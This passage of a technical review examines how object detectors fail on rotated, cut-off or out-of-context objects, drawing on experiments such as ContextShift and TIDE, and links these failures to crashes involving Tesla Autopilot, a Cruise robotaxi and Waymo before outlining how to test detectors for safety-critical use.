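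Metrics for flicker can rank the same detectors differently. *Following the Flow* (2026) uses the average length of an unbroken run of detections and the longest run of misses, both as a share of the time the object is present. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 30 frames and two detectors each miss three of them. The first misses frames 8, 16 and 24, and the second misses frames 14 to 16. The first has an average run of 23% and a longest gap of 3%, while the second has 45% and 10%, so the second is better on average run but worse on longest gap. The first detector's misses are harmless to a system that can bridge a single missing frame.

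*Albireo* (2026) is a system for detecting objects in video on small devices. When the detector misses an object that recently had a high confidence, the system keeps the object for at most two consecutive runs of the detector. Keeping objects for longer, such as five or eight runs, lowered accuracy because boxes remained after the objects had moved or left.

Another approach is to give the detector several frames at once. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), three adjacent frames raised a YOLO model's AP50 by 4.4 points, but nine lowered its precision and overall AP. Combining detections from separate frames afterwards is less certain to help. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) tried several ways of adjusting RF-DETR's scores with detections from earlier frames, and none beat the single-frame detector. However,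 the model's training data included the test images, and it scored 0.89 AP on them, which left little flicker to correct.

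## Are transformed objects missed, misnamed or misplaced?

AP can fall after a rotation for different reasons. If a pedestrian has fallen on the crossing, the detector may return no box, a well-placed box labelled "dog", or a correctly labelled box around only the legs. In *ContextShift*, the most detailed experiment on this question, detectors that no longer detected an object correctly after rotation usually returned no box for it. It is less clear whether they failed to respond to the object at all or gave it too low a score.

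### Six kinds of error

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) is a free tool that sorts detectors' errors by the class name the detector gave and by the box's IoU with the labelled object. It counts a box as well placed if its IoU is at least 0.5, and as background if it is below 0.1.

| Error | What the detector returns | False positive | Missed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | a well-placed box with the wrong name | yes | yes |
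| Position | the right name, but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Class and position | the wrong name and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Duplicate | a second good box for an object already found | yes | no |
| Background | a box that matches no object even roughly | yes | no |
| Missed | no box that fits one of the class or position errors | no | yes |

The last two columns follow *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), which uses the tool on underwater photographs. A misnamed or misplaced object normally adds one false positive and one false negative, while a missed object adds only a false negative. If false negatives rise and false positives don't, the detector probably missed most of the newly lost objects rather than misnaming or misplacing them.

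To measure how much each kind of error lowers AP, Bolya and colleagues correct one kind at a time in the original predictions and record how much AP rises. Some older tools correct the errors one after another, which exaggerates the effect of those corrected last. In the earlier street example, AP50 is 0.56. Removing the box around the mannequin raises it to 0.67, a gain of 0.11. But if the tester first corrects the box around the third pedestrian's legs, AP50 rises to 0.83, and removing the mannequin's box then adds 0.17.

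### One altered object per picture

For each test picture, the *ContextShift* software cuts one labelled object out of a COCO photograph, rotates, resizes or moves it, and puts it back. A network trained to remove objects from photographs fills the hole. The rotations are 45, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The five detectors are Faster R-CNN, the medium YOLO26, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE, with a confidence threshold of 0.25. The table gives their average results on the altered objects only. The rAUC is the area under the AP50 curve relative to the score on unaltered pictures.

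| Change | rAUC | False negatives | False positives | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.57 | +94% | +6% | −30% |
| Shrinking | 0.81 | +106% | −18% | −19% |
| Moving | 0.94 | +16% | −20% | −9% |
| Enlarging | 1.05 | −8% | +5% | +5% |

(For moved objects, the paper's own summary table gives the change in false negatives as −16.4%. The results for the five detectors average +16.4%, so the minus sign is a mistake.)

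Suppose a detector finds 73 of 100 upright objects, misses 27 and returns 10 false positives. If its false negatives rise by 94%, as in the first row, it misses 52 objects, 25 more than before. If it had misnamed or misplaced all 25, its false positives would have risen from 10 to 35. The 6% rise in the same row brings them only to about 11, and the total number of predictions falls from 83 to 59, a drop of 29%, close to the measured 30%. *ContextShift* calls this pattern suppression, as opposed to confusion.

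The change in false positives is a net figure, so it could understate how often objects are misnamed. Moving an object reduced false positives by 20%, perhaps because cutting it out also removed things the detector had mistaken for objects. If rotation had the same side effect, the invented detector would have dropped to 8 false positives and then gained three new ones, still far fewer than 25. However, these counts exclude wrong names with a confidence below 0.25.

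Faster R-CNN's false negatives rose by 147% and Deformable DETR's by 62%, but Deformable DETR had the larger drop in predictions, 41% compared with 24% for Faster R-CNN.

AP fell sharply at 45 and 90 degrees, partly recovered near 180 and fell again towards 270. *ContextShift* suggests that a half turn preserves an object's coarse structure, and takes the second fall as a sign that symmetry does not fully explain the pattern. But a rotation of 270 degrees is a quarter turn in the other direction, and detectors usually train on mirrored pictures too, so both quarter turns should be about equally hard for them.

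The choice of angles also affects the rAUC. With degrees on the horizontal axis, the 180-degree rotation has 40% of the weight and the 45-degree rotation only 10%, so the partial recovery at 180 degrees raises the average considerably. No angle was below 45 degrees, so we can infer little from the figure of 0.57 about performance on slightly tilted objects. Incorrect labels can't explain much of the loss, since three of the four angles are multiples of 90 degrees, where the new box can be calculated from the old one.

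When the researchers counted every labelled object in the same pictures, including the majority that had not changed, the rAUC for rotation was between 0.92 and 0.94, and false negatives rose by only 5% to 15%. A developer who looked only at this rAUC could easily overlook that the detectors had lost over 40% of their AP50 on the rotated objects.

Cutting and pasting can leave unnatural edges and a badly filled hole. *ContextShift* doesn't report a control test in which objects were cut out and put back without being rotated. The nearest substitute is the moved objects, which went through the same editing and had an rAUC of 0.94. This suggests that the editing itself probably explains little of the loss from rotation, though the comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different sets of pictures.

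Rotating an object in an upright scene changes both its fit with the surroundings and the pattern that reaches the network's filters. *ContextShift* presents rotation as a change of context. When Borji flipped whole pictures upside down, Faster R-CNN kept 47% of its AP50. In *ContextShift*, where only the object turned, its rAUC was 0.51. These results don't suggest that the mismatch with the scene harms detection more than the rotation of the object itself, though the two tests used different angles and pictures.

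### Lost boxes or low scores

A detector can miss an object because it produces no box for the object or because the box's confidence is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold can recover the object only in the second case. *ContextShift* separates the two cases by lowering the threshold to 0.01 and measuring candidate existence, the share of labelled objects with at least one box at an IoU of 0.5 or more. For objects with a candidate both before and after the change, it also compares the highest scores.

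| Change | Objects with a candidate | Score of the remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Shrinking | −7.7% | −1.2% |
| Moving | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| Background of blurry noise | −8.4% | −6.3% |
| New scene, least typical fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| New scene, middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| New scene, most typical fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

*ContextShift* concludes that detectors mainly fail to form candidates, but these figures don't show that for rotation. The number of objects found by the invented detector fell by a third, from 73 to 48, while candidate existence fell by only 1.6%. Under the paper's own guide to reading such results, small changes in both columns count as a "threshold artifact only" if a very low threshold also recovers nearly all the lost recall.

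One possible explanation is that the 1.6% covers all the labelled objects in each picture. The paper restricts the count to the altered object for new scenes, but doesn't say whether it does so for rotation. rAUC fell about six times as much on the rotated objects as on all objects. If the same ratio held for candidate existence, the fall on rotated objects would be about 10%, still well below a third.

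The definition also doesn't require the candidate to have the right class. If a detector puts a good box around a rotated car but labels it a boat with a confidence of 0.1, the car still has a candidate. A threshold of 0.25 removes that box, so the car counts as missed. Many of the rotated objects may have had a box with the wrong class or a low score. *ContextShift* reports that part of the lost recall never returned, even at thresholds near zero, but it gives no separate number for rotation.

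The evidence that detectors lose candidate boxes is much stronger when the scene changes. Those measurements cover only the altered object, and in the least typical scenes the number of candidate boxes fell far more than the scores of those that remained. However, the difference between a lost box and a low score is partly one of degree, since a box whose confidence drops from 0.3 to 0.005 counts as lost.

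In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined two detectors' boxes before the final filtering and, using a confidence threshold of 0.3, traced each missed object to the component that had failed. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of COCO's objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No well-placed box among the initial candidates | 20.0% | 5.9% |
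| Refinement moved a well-placed box away | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier scored every well-placed box as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier gave a well-placed box another name | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Non-maximum suppression deleted the well-placed box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

For most of the missed objects, the network produced a well-placed box, but its classifier labelled the contents as background. In the final output, this looks the same as if there had never been a box. Miller and colleagues used ordinary pictures and did not test transformer detectors.

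They also found that the component that draws boxes is usually not the cause of a misplaced box. For example, a detector may draw a good box around a pedestrian's whole body but give a higher confidence to a poor box around the legs. Suppression then deletes the good box, so a badly ranked class score causes a position error.

### When detectors get the name wrong

Detectors misname some rotated objects. Miller and colleagues also tested photographs in which a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of these objects and RetinaNet missed 48.5%. In about 56% and 64% of those misses, the detector gave the object the wrong name, compared with 12% and 10% on COCO. The researchers suspect that the training pictures contained too few views of this kind.

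This seems to contradict ContextShift, but the tests differ in several ways. The person turned the objects in depth, which exposed new surfaces, while ContextShift rotated flat cut-outs. Cups and bottles also resemble other COCO classes, such as bowls and vases, so they may be easier to misname than a bus or a giraffe. And Miller and colleagues counted a miss as misnaming if any well-placed box scored above 0.3 for another class, even if that box didn't reach the final output.

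Image classifiers misname unusual poses in great variety. Alcorn and colleagues found that 30 objects in random poses received 990 of the 1,000 names that Inception-v3 can give. A classifier has to choose a name, however, while a detector can leave the object out. Inception-v3's median confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. If detectors are similarly unsure about strange poses, many of their wrong names would fall below the confidence threshold, and the user would see a miss. (The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, so this is only a plausible link.)

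Borji sorted the errors on upside-down pictures by type. The table shows how many points of AP50 FCOS gained when each type was corrected. Its AP50 was 62.6 on upright pictures and 30.2 on upside-down ones.

| Correction, in the order applied | Upright | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove boxes on background or on other classes | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| Correct the positions | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Remove duplicates | 4.6 | 8.5 |
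| Add the missed objects | 14.6 | 34.4 |

Every kind of error lowered the score more on flipped pictures, and missed objects accounted for most of the extra loss. But Borji corrected the errors one after another, with missed objects last, the method that Bolya and colleagues criticise. Borji also analysed each class separately, so a car misnamed as a boat counts as both a false boat and a missed car. Some of the 34.4 points attributed to missed objects therefore come from misnamed ones.

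### How much the surroundings matter

*ContextShift* also keeps the objects unchanged and replaces their backgrounds. The average rAUC was 0.95 on plain colours, 0.91 on smooth gradients and 0.82 on blurry noise. False negatives rose by 13%, 20% and 32% respectively. False positives fell by 37% to 52%, presumably because the new backgrounds contained little that a detector could mistake for an object.

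Detectors did worse on average when the background was a real scene. The researchers took the objects from 1,079 single-object pictures and pasted them into photographs of places where a detector had found no objects. Across the five detectors, the rAUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, and false negatives rose by 90% to 227%. The percentages are high partly because detectors rarely miss the only object in a picture, so there were few false negatives to begin with. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise, 227%, but its rAUC was 0.89. If it had missed 5 objects in 100 before the change, it would have missed about 16 afterwards.

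To measure how well an object o suits a place p, *ContextShift* uses normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p))

Here P(o) is the share of pictures that contain the object, P(p) the share that show the place, and P(o, p) the share with both. Suppose 5% of pictures contain an oven, 10% show a kitchen and 4% show an oven in a kitchen. By chance, 0.5% would show both, so the combination is eight times as common as expected, and the NPMI is 3 / 4.64, or 0.65. An NPMI of zero means the object and place appear together as often as expected by chance. In the researchers' data, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

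Detectors did best with combinations near zero and worse at both extremes. *ContextShift* suggests that an unlikely scene gives few clues that the object is there, while a very typical scene predicts the object's size, position and lighting in detail, and a pasted object doesn't match those predictions.

The curve was similar on ordinary COCO pictures, which nobody had edited, so pasting can't be the cause there. Compared with the middle fifth of objects, AP50 was 23% to 35% lower for the fifth that least suited their scenes and 6% to 14% lower for the fifth that suited them best. But the five groups contain different objects, so context may not explain all the differences in AP between them. Books, for example, usually appear in typical places such as libraries, but they are also small and crowded together.

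A control experiment suggests that much of the harm comes from replacing the scene at all. The researchers ordered scenes by how similar the place name's spelling was to the object name's, which has nothing to do with appearance, and false negatives still rose by 40% to 126% on average. The pattern also held across five ways of blending the object into the new scene, from plain pasting to heavy smoothing.

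Earlier studies looked at how pasting an object into a picture affects detection of the other objects in it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in some places and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting cups and books elsewhere in the room, and labelled a chair as a couch.

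They then measured how often pasted objects disturbed the detection of the original ones, using 29 pictures and a dense grid of positions. With a required average overlap of 0.5, this happened in 20.6% of positions, or 15.9% if they ignored changes of name, so lost or shifted boxes caused most of the disturbance. Where the pasted object covered nothing the detector had found, disturbance occurred in only 4.5% of positions, so covering other objects explains much of the effect.

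Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to features that mix information from the object and its surroundings. In one picture, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label, but also blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box did. When the researchers then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to dog.

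Wang (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, inserted one extra object into pictures where it overlapped no other object. This changed the other detections in 38,345 of 292,206 pictures, or 13%, across eight detectors, four of them commercial services. The method chose positions that were likely to cause errors and then tried variations on those that did, so 13% is not the rate for a random position. Wang checked errors by hand and found only objects that were no longer detected and detections of things that were not there, with no wrong names or badly placed boxes.

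Other results suggest that detectors can cope with odd surroundings. Borji pasted nine kinds of object into 100 fashion photographs and saw no dramatic failure. The four detectors averaged between 50 and 65 AP50, with 87 for bears but only 6 for surfboards. Borji did not test the same objects in normal surroundings, so the drop in AP50 is unknown. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes the opposite test, in which software painted seals out of pictures of ice. The detections vanished in 36 of 44 pictures, so this detector relied much more on the seals than on the ice around them.

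### Retraining on altered objects

*ContextShift* also tests whether training on edited pictures helps. The researchers retrained the medium YOLO26 on COCO alone, and then on COCO plus about 11,000 edited pictures, with a separate run for each kind of edit. Adding rotated objects raised the rAUC for rotation from 0.59 to 0.82, removing more than half of the loss. Other edits involved similar cutting and pasting but raised it to 0.66 at most. The detector therefore seems to have learned about rotation and not just the marks of editing. Training and testing used the same four angles, so the result may not hold for angles in between.

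The benefit hardly carried over to other changes. Training on new backgrounds raised the average rAUC on the four other tests from 0.872 to 0.879, a gain of less than one point. The paper reports a gain of 11.3 points because it compares the retrained detector's average on those four tests with the ordinary detector's average on all five, including new backgrounds, where the ordinary detector scored only 0.35. With the same correction, the gain from training on rotated objects falls from 4.7 points to 0.4. Each kind of edit had only one training run, so differences this small may be chance.

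On unedited pictures, training with rotated objects raised the reported AP50 from 0.877 to 0.899 and reduced missed objects per picture from 0.123 to 0.101. The AP50 and the misses per picture add up to exactly 1 in all nine versions of the detector. This would be unlikely with a real AP, and it suggests that the reported AP50 is the recall on one chosen object per picture. The detector also made 29% more predictions. False positives don't lower recall, and the paper doesn't count them for this test, so it is unclear how many of the extra boxes were correct.

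## Where do these failures endanger people?

If a detector misses an object on the road, a crash can follow within seconds. Cars have driven into overturned trucks, and a driverless taxi dragged a fallen pedestrian along the street. Such accidents can also happen because the vehicle fails to track objects, predict their motion or decide correctly when to brake. Searches in December 2026 found no official report that attributes a death to an object's rotation or truncation.

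### Overturned trucks

On 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a truck lying on its side on a motorway in Taiwan. Both drivers were unhurt. Footage described in Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) shows another vehicle slowing down and driving around the truck. International Business Times reported that police found in a preliminary investigation that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Searches found no technical account of what the car's sensors registered.

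Eleven months later, at about 2:30 in the morning, another Model 3 hit a truck that had overturned five minutes earlier in Fontana, California. The Tesla's driver died. According to ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021), the car also hit the truck's driver and a motorist who had stopped to help, and both suffered major injuries.

The best available evidence on perception in this crash comes from a Wall Street Journal video of July 2024, transcribed by VoiceTube. The Journal showed experts the car's video and some of its data. They thought Autopilot did not recognise the trailer, probably because its training had not included overturned double trailers and the trailer's lights were in unusual positions. Their explanation fits the laboratory results on rotated objects, but it is an outside interpretation. Tesla replied that the car had warned the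 driver 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had started braking before the impact. If so, the system responded to something, but too late to prevent the crash. NBC DFW reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had opened an investigation, but the searches found no published report from it.

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) summarises a wider review of Autopilot crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. At 68 mph, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, more than twice the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. NHTSA blamed the crashes on inattentive drivers combined with hazards that Autopilot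 couldn't handle. The review didn't separate missed detections from planning errors or record how many obstacles were lying on their sides, so we can't tell from it what share of the crashes involved rotation.

In many cases the car eventually detected the obstacle. NHTSA had earlier analysed Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, where police cars or fire engines often stand at odd angles. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* reported that a collision warning sounded just before impact in most of these crashes, and automatic braking intervened in about half. A test on single images would count detections in the frames just before impact as successes.

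A crash can also happen without a malfunction. In 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a tractor-trailer that was crossing its path. NHTSA found that the car's driver-assistance technologies were functional but did not respond, and its investigator found no anomaly in their performance.

### The Cruise crash

The most detailed public account of a perception failure concerns a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath, but she survived.

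The engineering firm Exponent analysed the causes as part of an investigation that Cruise commissioned, and Cruise (2024) released the report with large parts blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's timelines into one. The table shows the main events, in seconds before or after the taxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened | What the taxi's system did |
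|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian | Had tracked her for 35 seconds, but did not consider a collision with the Nissan |
| −2.0 | The Nissan was carrying her along | Lost track of her, then recognised her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She landed face down in the taxi's lane | Did not brake |
| −0.3 | She lay in front of the taxi | Classified her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | She lay in front of the taxi | Began to brake and steer because something occupied the space ahead |
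| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped | Judged that it had not yet reached a suitable stopping place |
| 1.83 | The taxi moved off, dragging her | Tried to pull over |
| 5.8 | One wheel was turning at a different speed from the others | Treated this as a fault and began to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest | |

The system recognised the pedestrian reliably while she was upright and in clear view, and became unreliable within a second of the first collision. We would expect this pattern from the experiments on unusual poses. But she was also tumbling over the Nissan at night, and Exponent's published findings do not separate the effects of her pose, her overlap with the car and her sudden movement.

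Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely only by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Yet the report also concludes that the crash may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the timeline, since the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, leaving the system about two seconds to react.

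The cause of the dragging is clearer. Just before impact, the taxi's own body hid all but the pedestrian's raised leg from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses. The system therefore had the wrong position for her, recorded a side impact, and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move. Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of this second movement, since after a collision the system treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian.

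A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi came to rest. The system briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The taxi might have stayed where it was if the detector had recognised them as part of a person, but Exponent's published findings do not include that conclusion.

Remote operators connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for them. In the following days, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve detection of pedestrians near or under a vehicle. Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "edge case" and kept the fleet running, according to passages from the investigation quoted by The Autopian (2024). California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the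 company recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

### A towed pickup and newer cases

A vehicle at an odd angle can cause a crash even if the detector finds it. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

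Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion and doesn't mention a missed detection. A plausible explanation is that vehicles usually move in the direction they face, and this pickup was moving backwards. Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

Two newer accidents resemble the Cruise crash, but their causes are not established, and searches turned up no official finding about perception in either case. On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Hello hit two people in Zhuzhou, and bystanders and police had to lift the car off one of them. The police commissioned technical tests of the car, and the service remained suspended, according to the AI Incident Database's *Baidu Apollo RT6* page. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo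 in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

### Where tilted and cut-off views are routine

Overturned trucks are rare, but some cameras tilt every day. An aircraft in a level, balanced turn banks by an angle φ that depends on its speed v, the radius r of the turn and the acceleration of gravity g:

tan φ = v² / (g r)

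A small fixed-wing drone flying at 15 metres per second in a circle of 40-metre radius has to bank by 30 degrees. If its camera is fixed facing forward, the picture tilts by the same angle, which is enough to reduce RetinaNet's AP by about a quarter in Kalra and colleagues' tests.

A motorised mount can keep the camera level, or software can use the tilt angle to straighten the picture. An accelerometer alone can't measure that angle during a banked turn, because the turn adds a sideways force that makes the tilted aircraft appear level. The drone also needs a gyroscope or a visible horizon.

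When a ship rolls, the image from a forward-facing camera rotates, whereas the image from a sideways-facing camera moves up or down. If a sideways-facing camera has a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image and a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees, a 15-degree roll moves the horizon by about 445 pixels. A horizon that started in the middle of the image ends up about 95 pixels from the edge, and a nearby boat may be partly outside the frame.

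Hand-held and head-worn cameras tilt whenever the user does. A phone's gravity sensor normally determines which way is up, but this fails when the user points the camera at the floor, because gravity then runs along the camera's line of sight. A blind person using an app that warns about obstacles on the ground would often point the camera this way.

A fall is the most important event for a care-home camera to detect, but furniture often hides part of the person's body. Ambulance crews, police officers and road workers also deal with people lying on the ground, often close to moving traffic.

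A camera knocked out of alignment affects every picture until someone notices. If the camera has twisted around its line of sight, the picture is tilted. If it has turned to the left or right, the detector may still find every pedestrian, but the vehicle calculates the wrong positions for them. An error of 2 degrees shifts the calculated position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by 1.7 metres, enough to place someone who is at the edge of a lane in its middle, or someone who is in the road on the pavement.

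A camera's frame often cuts off objects very close to the vehicle. For example, a level camera 1.2 metres above the road with a 50-degree vertical field of view covers heights from 0.73 to 1.67 metres at a distance of one metre, so it shows only 55% of a person 1.7 metres tall. A person lying down, with a body 0.3 metres high, is completely below the frame when closer than about 1.9 metres. Wider lenses and extra cameras reduce this blind area, but they usually don't show what is under the vehicle.

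Someone who wants a detector to miss an object can also exploit its weakness to rotation deliberately.

### Why a missed object is usually worse than a false alarm

If a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, it usually loses a few seconds. If it fails to brake for one who is, that person may die. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is really there, M the harm from not braking for a real one and F the harm from braking needlessly. Braking is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

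p > F / (F + M)

If a missed pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake even at a probability of 0.1%. (A detector's confidence score is not a reliable probability, so nobody can simply set the threshold to 0.001.)

Tesla's "phantom braking" shows how mild false alarms can be. Drivers reported cars slowing by 10 to 20 mph on fast roads with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, with no collisions or injuries. The 211 frontal crashes in the Autopilot review led to 14 deaths. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NHTSA selected the 211 cases for being crashes, but they illustrate the difference in danger between false alarms and missed objects. A driver feels unwanted braking at once and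 can press the accelerator, but gets no signal when the system misses a truck.

False alarms limit how cautious a system can be. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. If one picture in 10,000 led to needless braking, the car would brake needlessly about 11 times an hour, and hard braking in dense traffic can cause a rear-end collision. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring an object to appear in several consecutive pictures before the car brakes, but waiting for three more pictures takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 68 mph travels three metres.

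Pressure to avoid needless stops can also make a system less safe. Before the October crash, Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis that blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design its taxis to clear the lane after a collision instead of waiting for help.

### When tracking and other sensors help

A tracker links detections from one picture to the next and predicts where each object will be, so it can fill the gap when the detector misses a pedestrian in one picture. How much this helps depends on whether the misses are independent. If a detector misses a fallen person in 30% of pictures at random, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 6 in a million. The average miss rate is also about 30% if the detector never detects one fallen person in ten, because of their pose, and misses the others in 22% of pictures. In that case, taking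 more pictures does not help it detect that one person in ten.

Rotation and truncation tend to cause the second pattern, because an overturned truck stays overturned from frame to frame. A tracker also can't start without a first detection. It helps more when someone falls in view of the camera, because the system has already detected that person upright. The Cruise taxi had made such a detection, but its tracking then failed. The Albireo video system drops an object after the detector misses it in two runs, which suits a flickering box but not a person who has disappeared beneath a bumper.

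A second camera helps most if it has a different view, because a pedestrian cut off in one picture may be whole in the other. Suppose each of two cameras misses 10% of fallen people and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either camera reports a person, it misses 1% of fallen people and brakes needlessly in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both do, it almost never brakes needlessly but misses 19% of fallen people. However, two cameras on the same vehicle tilt together and usually feed networks trained on similar photographs, so they may miss the same people. If they always do, the miss rate stays at 10% under either rule.

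The Wall Street Journal video describes a 2021 crash near Los Angeles in which a Tesla hit a crashed pickup on the road at full speed. One of the car's cameras had registered the pickup and another had not. A former Tesla employee who had labelled training pictures said that badly calibrated cameras often placed the same object in different positions. He was speaking about the cameras in general, so his account doesn't establish the cause of this crash.

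Lidar can detect an obstacle without classifying it. A truck on its side reflects laser pulses as an upright one does, so software that only checks whether the space ahead is free doesn't need to have learned what an overturned truck looks like. In the Cruise crash, the check for occupied space triggered the brakes when classification had become unreliable. Lidar also fails when the vehicle's own body blocks its view, as happened moments later in that crash, or when the software ignores clusters of points it can't classify. More sensors probably wouldn't have prevented the Waymo collisions, because the software mispredicted the pickup's motion.

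Radar works in the dark and measures distance and relative speed, but many driver-assistance systems disregard radar echoes from stationary objects unless a camera confirms them. Otherwise, bridges, road signs and manhole covers would cause constant false alarms. An overturned truck is also stationary, and the camera that would have to confirm it is likely to miss it. The cars in Taiwan and Fontana probably both had radar, because Tesla didn't switch to cameras alone until mid-2021.

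The driver is the last safeguard in a driver-assistance system. NHTSA could determine how the driver responded in 135 of the frontal crashes. In 82% of those 135, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

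## How can a detector be tested before safety-critical use?

Before using a detector near people, a developer needs to know the largest tilt, the smallest visible part of a person and the greatest distance at which the detector still works well enough. A benchmark score doesn't provide these limits, but the developer can find them by making the test harder step by step until the detector fails too often, and then use the system only within the range where it passed. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, searched for such limits in bad weather and difficult light. Much of their method also works for rotation and truncation.

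### Searching for the point of failure

Pettersen and Zhu used 100 pictures, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. Software added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness to each picture at strengths from 0 to 100%, in steps of 2.5%. For each picture they recorded the first failure coefficient (FFC), the lowest strength at which the detector's answer no longer matched its answer on the unaltered picture. They then averaged the results (AFFC):

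FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) does not match M(x) }, AFFC = (1 / |T|) Σ FFC(x)

Here M is the detector, φ(x, i) is the picture x with the condition added at strength i, and T is the set of test pictures. Two answers match if they have the same class and their boxes overlap enough.

Over all seven conditions, Faster R-CNN had an average first failure of 71.9%, compared with 43.5% for the small YOLO11 and 43.0% for the small YOLOv5. In fog, its average was about 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that relying on it in thicker fog can be considered dangerous. But an average is a poor safety limit, because the detector fails on many pictures well before it. Suppose first failures average 70% with a standard deviation of 25 points and roughly follow a bell curve. The detector would then have failed on half the pictures by 70%, and on one in 20 by 29%. The spread in the experiment was sometimes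 this large, with one model having a standard deviation of 25.1 points in fog.

The test also tracked only the best-recognised object in each picture, so a detector could miss a distant pedestrian at 10% fog and still pass at 60% because it kept finding a nearby car. A test for use near people has to check whether the detector finds every person in the picture.

Rotation and truncation are easier to measure than weather because they can be stated directly, as a tilt of 15 degrees or a crop that removes 30% of a person. Pettersen and Zhu point out that someone still has to convert their fog strengths into visibility in metres. Their snow effect lowered confidence sharply at the weakest setting, but confidence recovered at stronger settings.

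Pettersen and Zhu raised the strength one step at a time because they did not know whether a detector that fails at one strength also fails at all higher ones. A detector that fails at one rotation angle may work at a larger one, since accuracy partly recovers near a half turn. Detectors also fail at isolated positions, as the one-pixel tests showed, so a sweep in finer steps tends to find an earlier first failure. A better limit for rotation than the first failure is the angle at which the detector misses too large a share of the people in the whole test set.

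### A procedure for tilt, truncation and distance

Take a delivery vehicle with a forward-facing camera that has to stop for pedestrians. A test could proceed as follows:

1. State the conditions expected in use. For example, the camera may tilt by up to 20 degrees, pedestrians may stand, sit or lie, the frame may cut off their feet, head or one side, and they may be 1 to 40 metres away. Include combinations, such as a person who is both lying down and partly outside the frame.
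2. Collect the pictures. Software can imitate a tilted camera by rotating stored photographs, and real footage from a tilted camera can confirm that the results agree. People lying on the road need new photographs.
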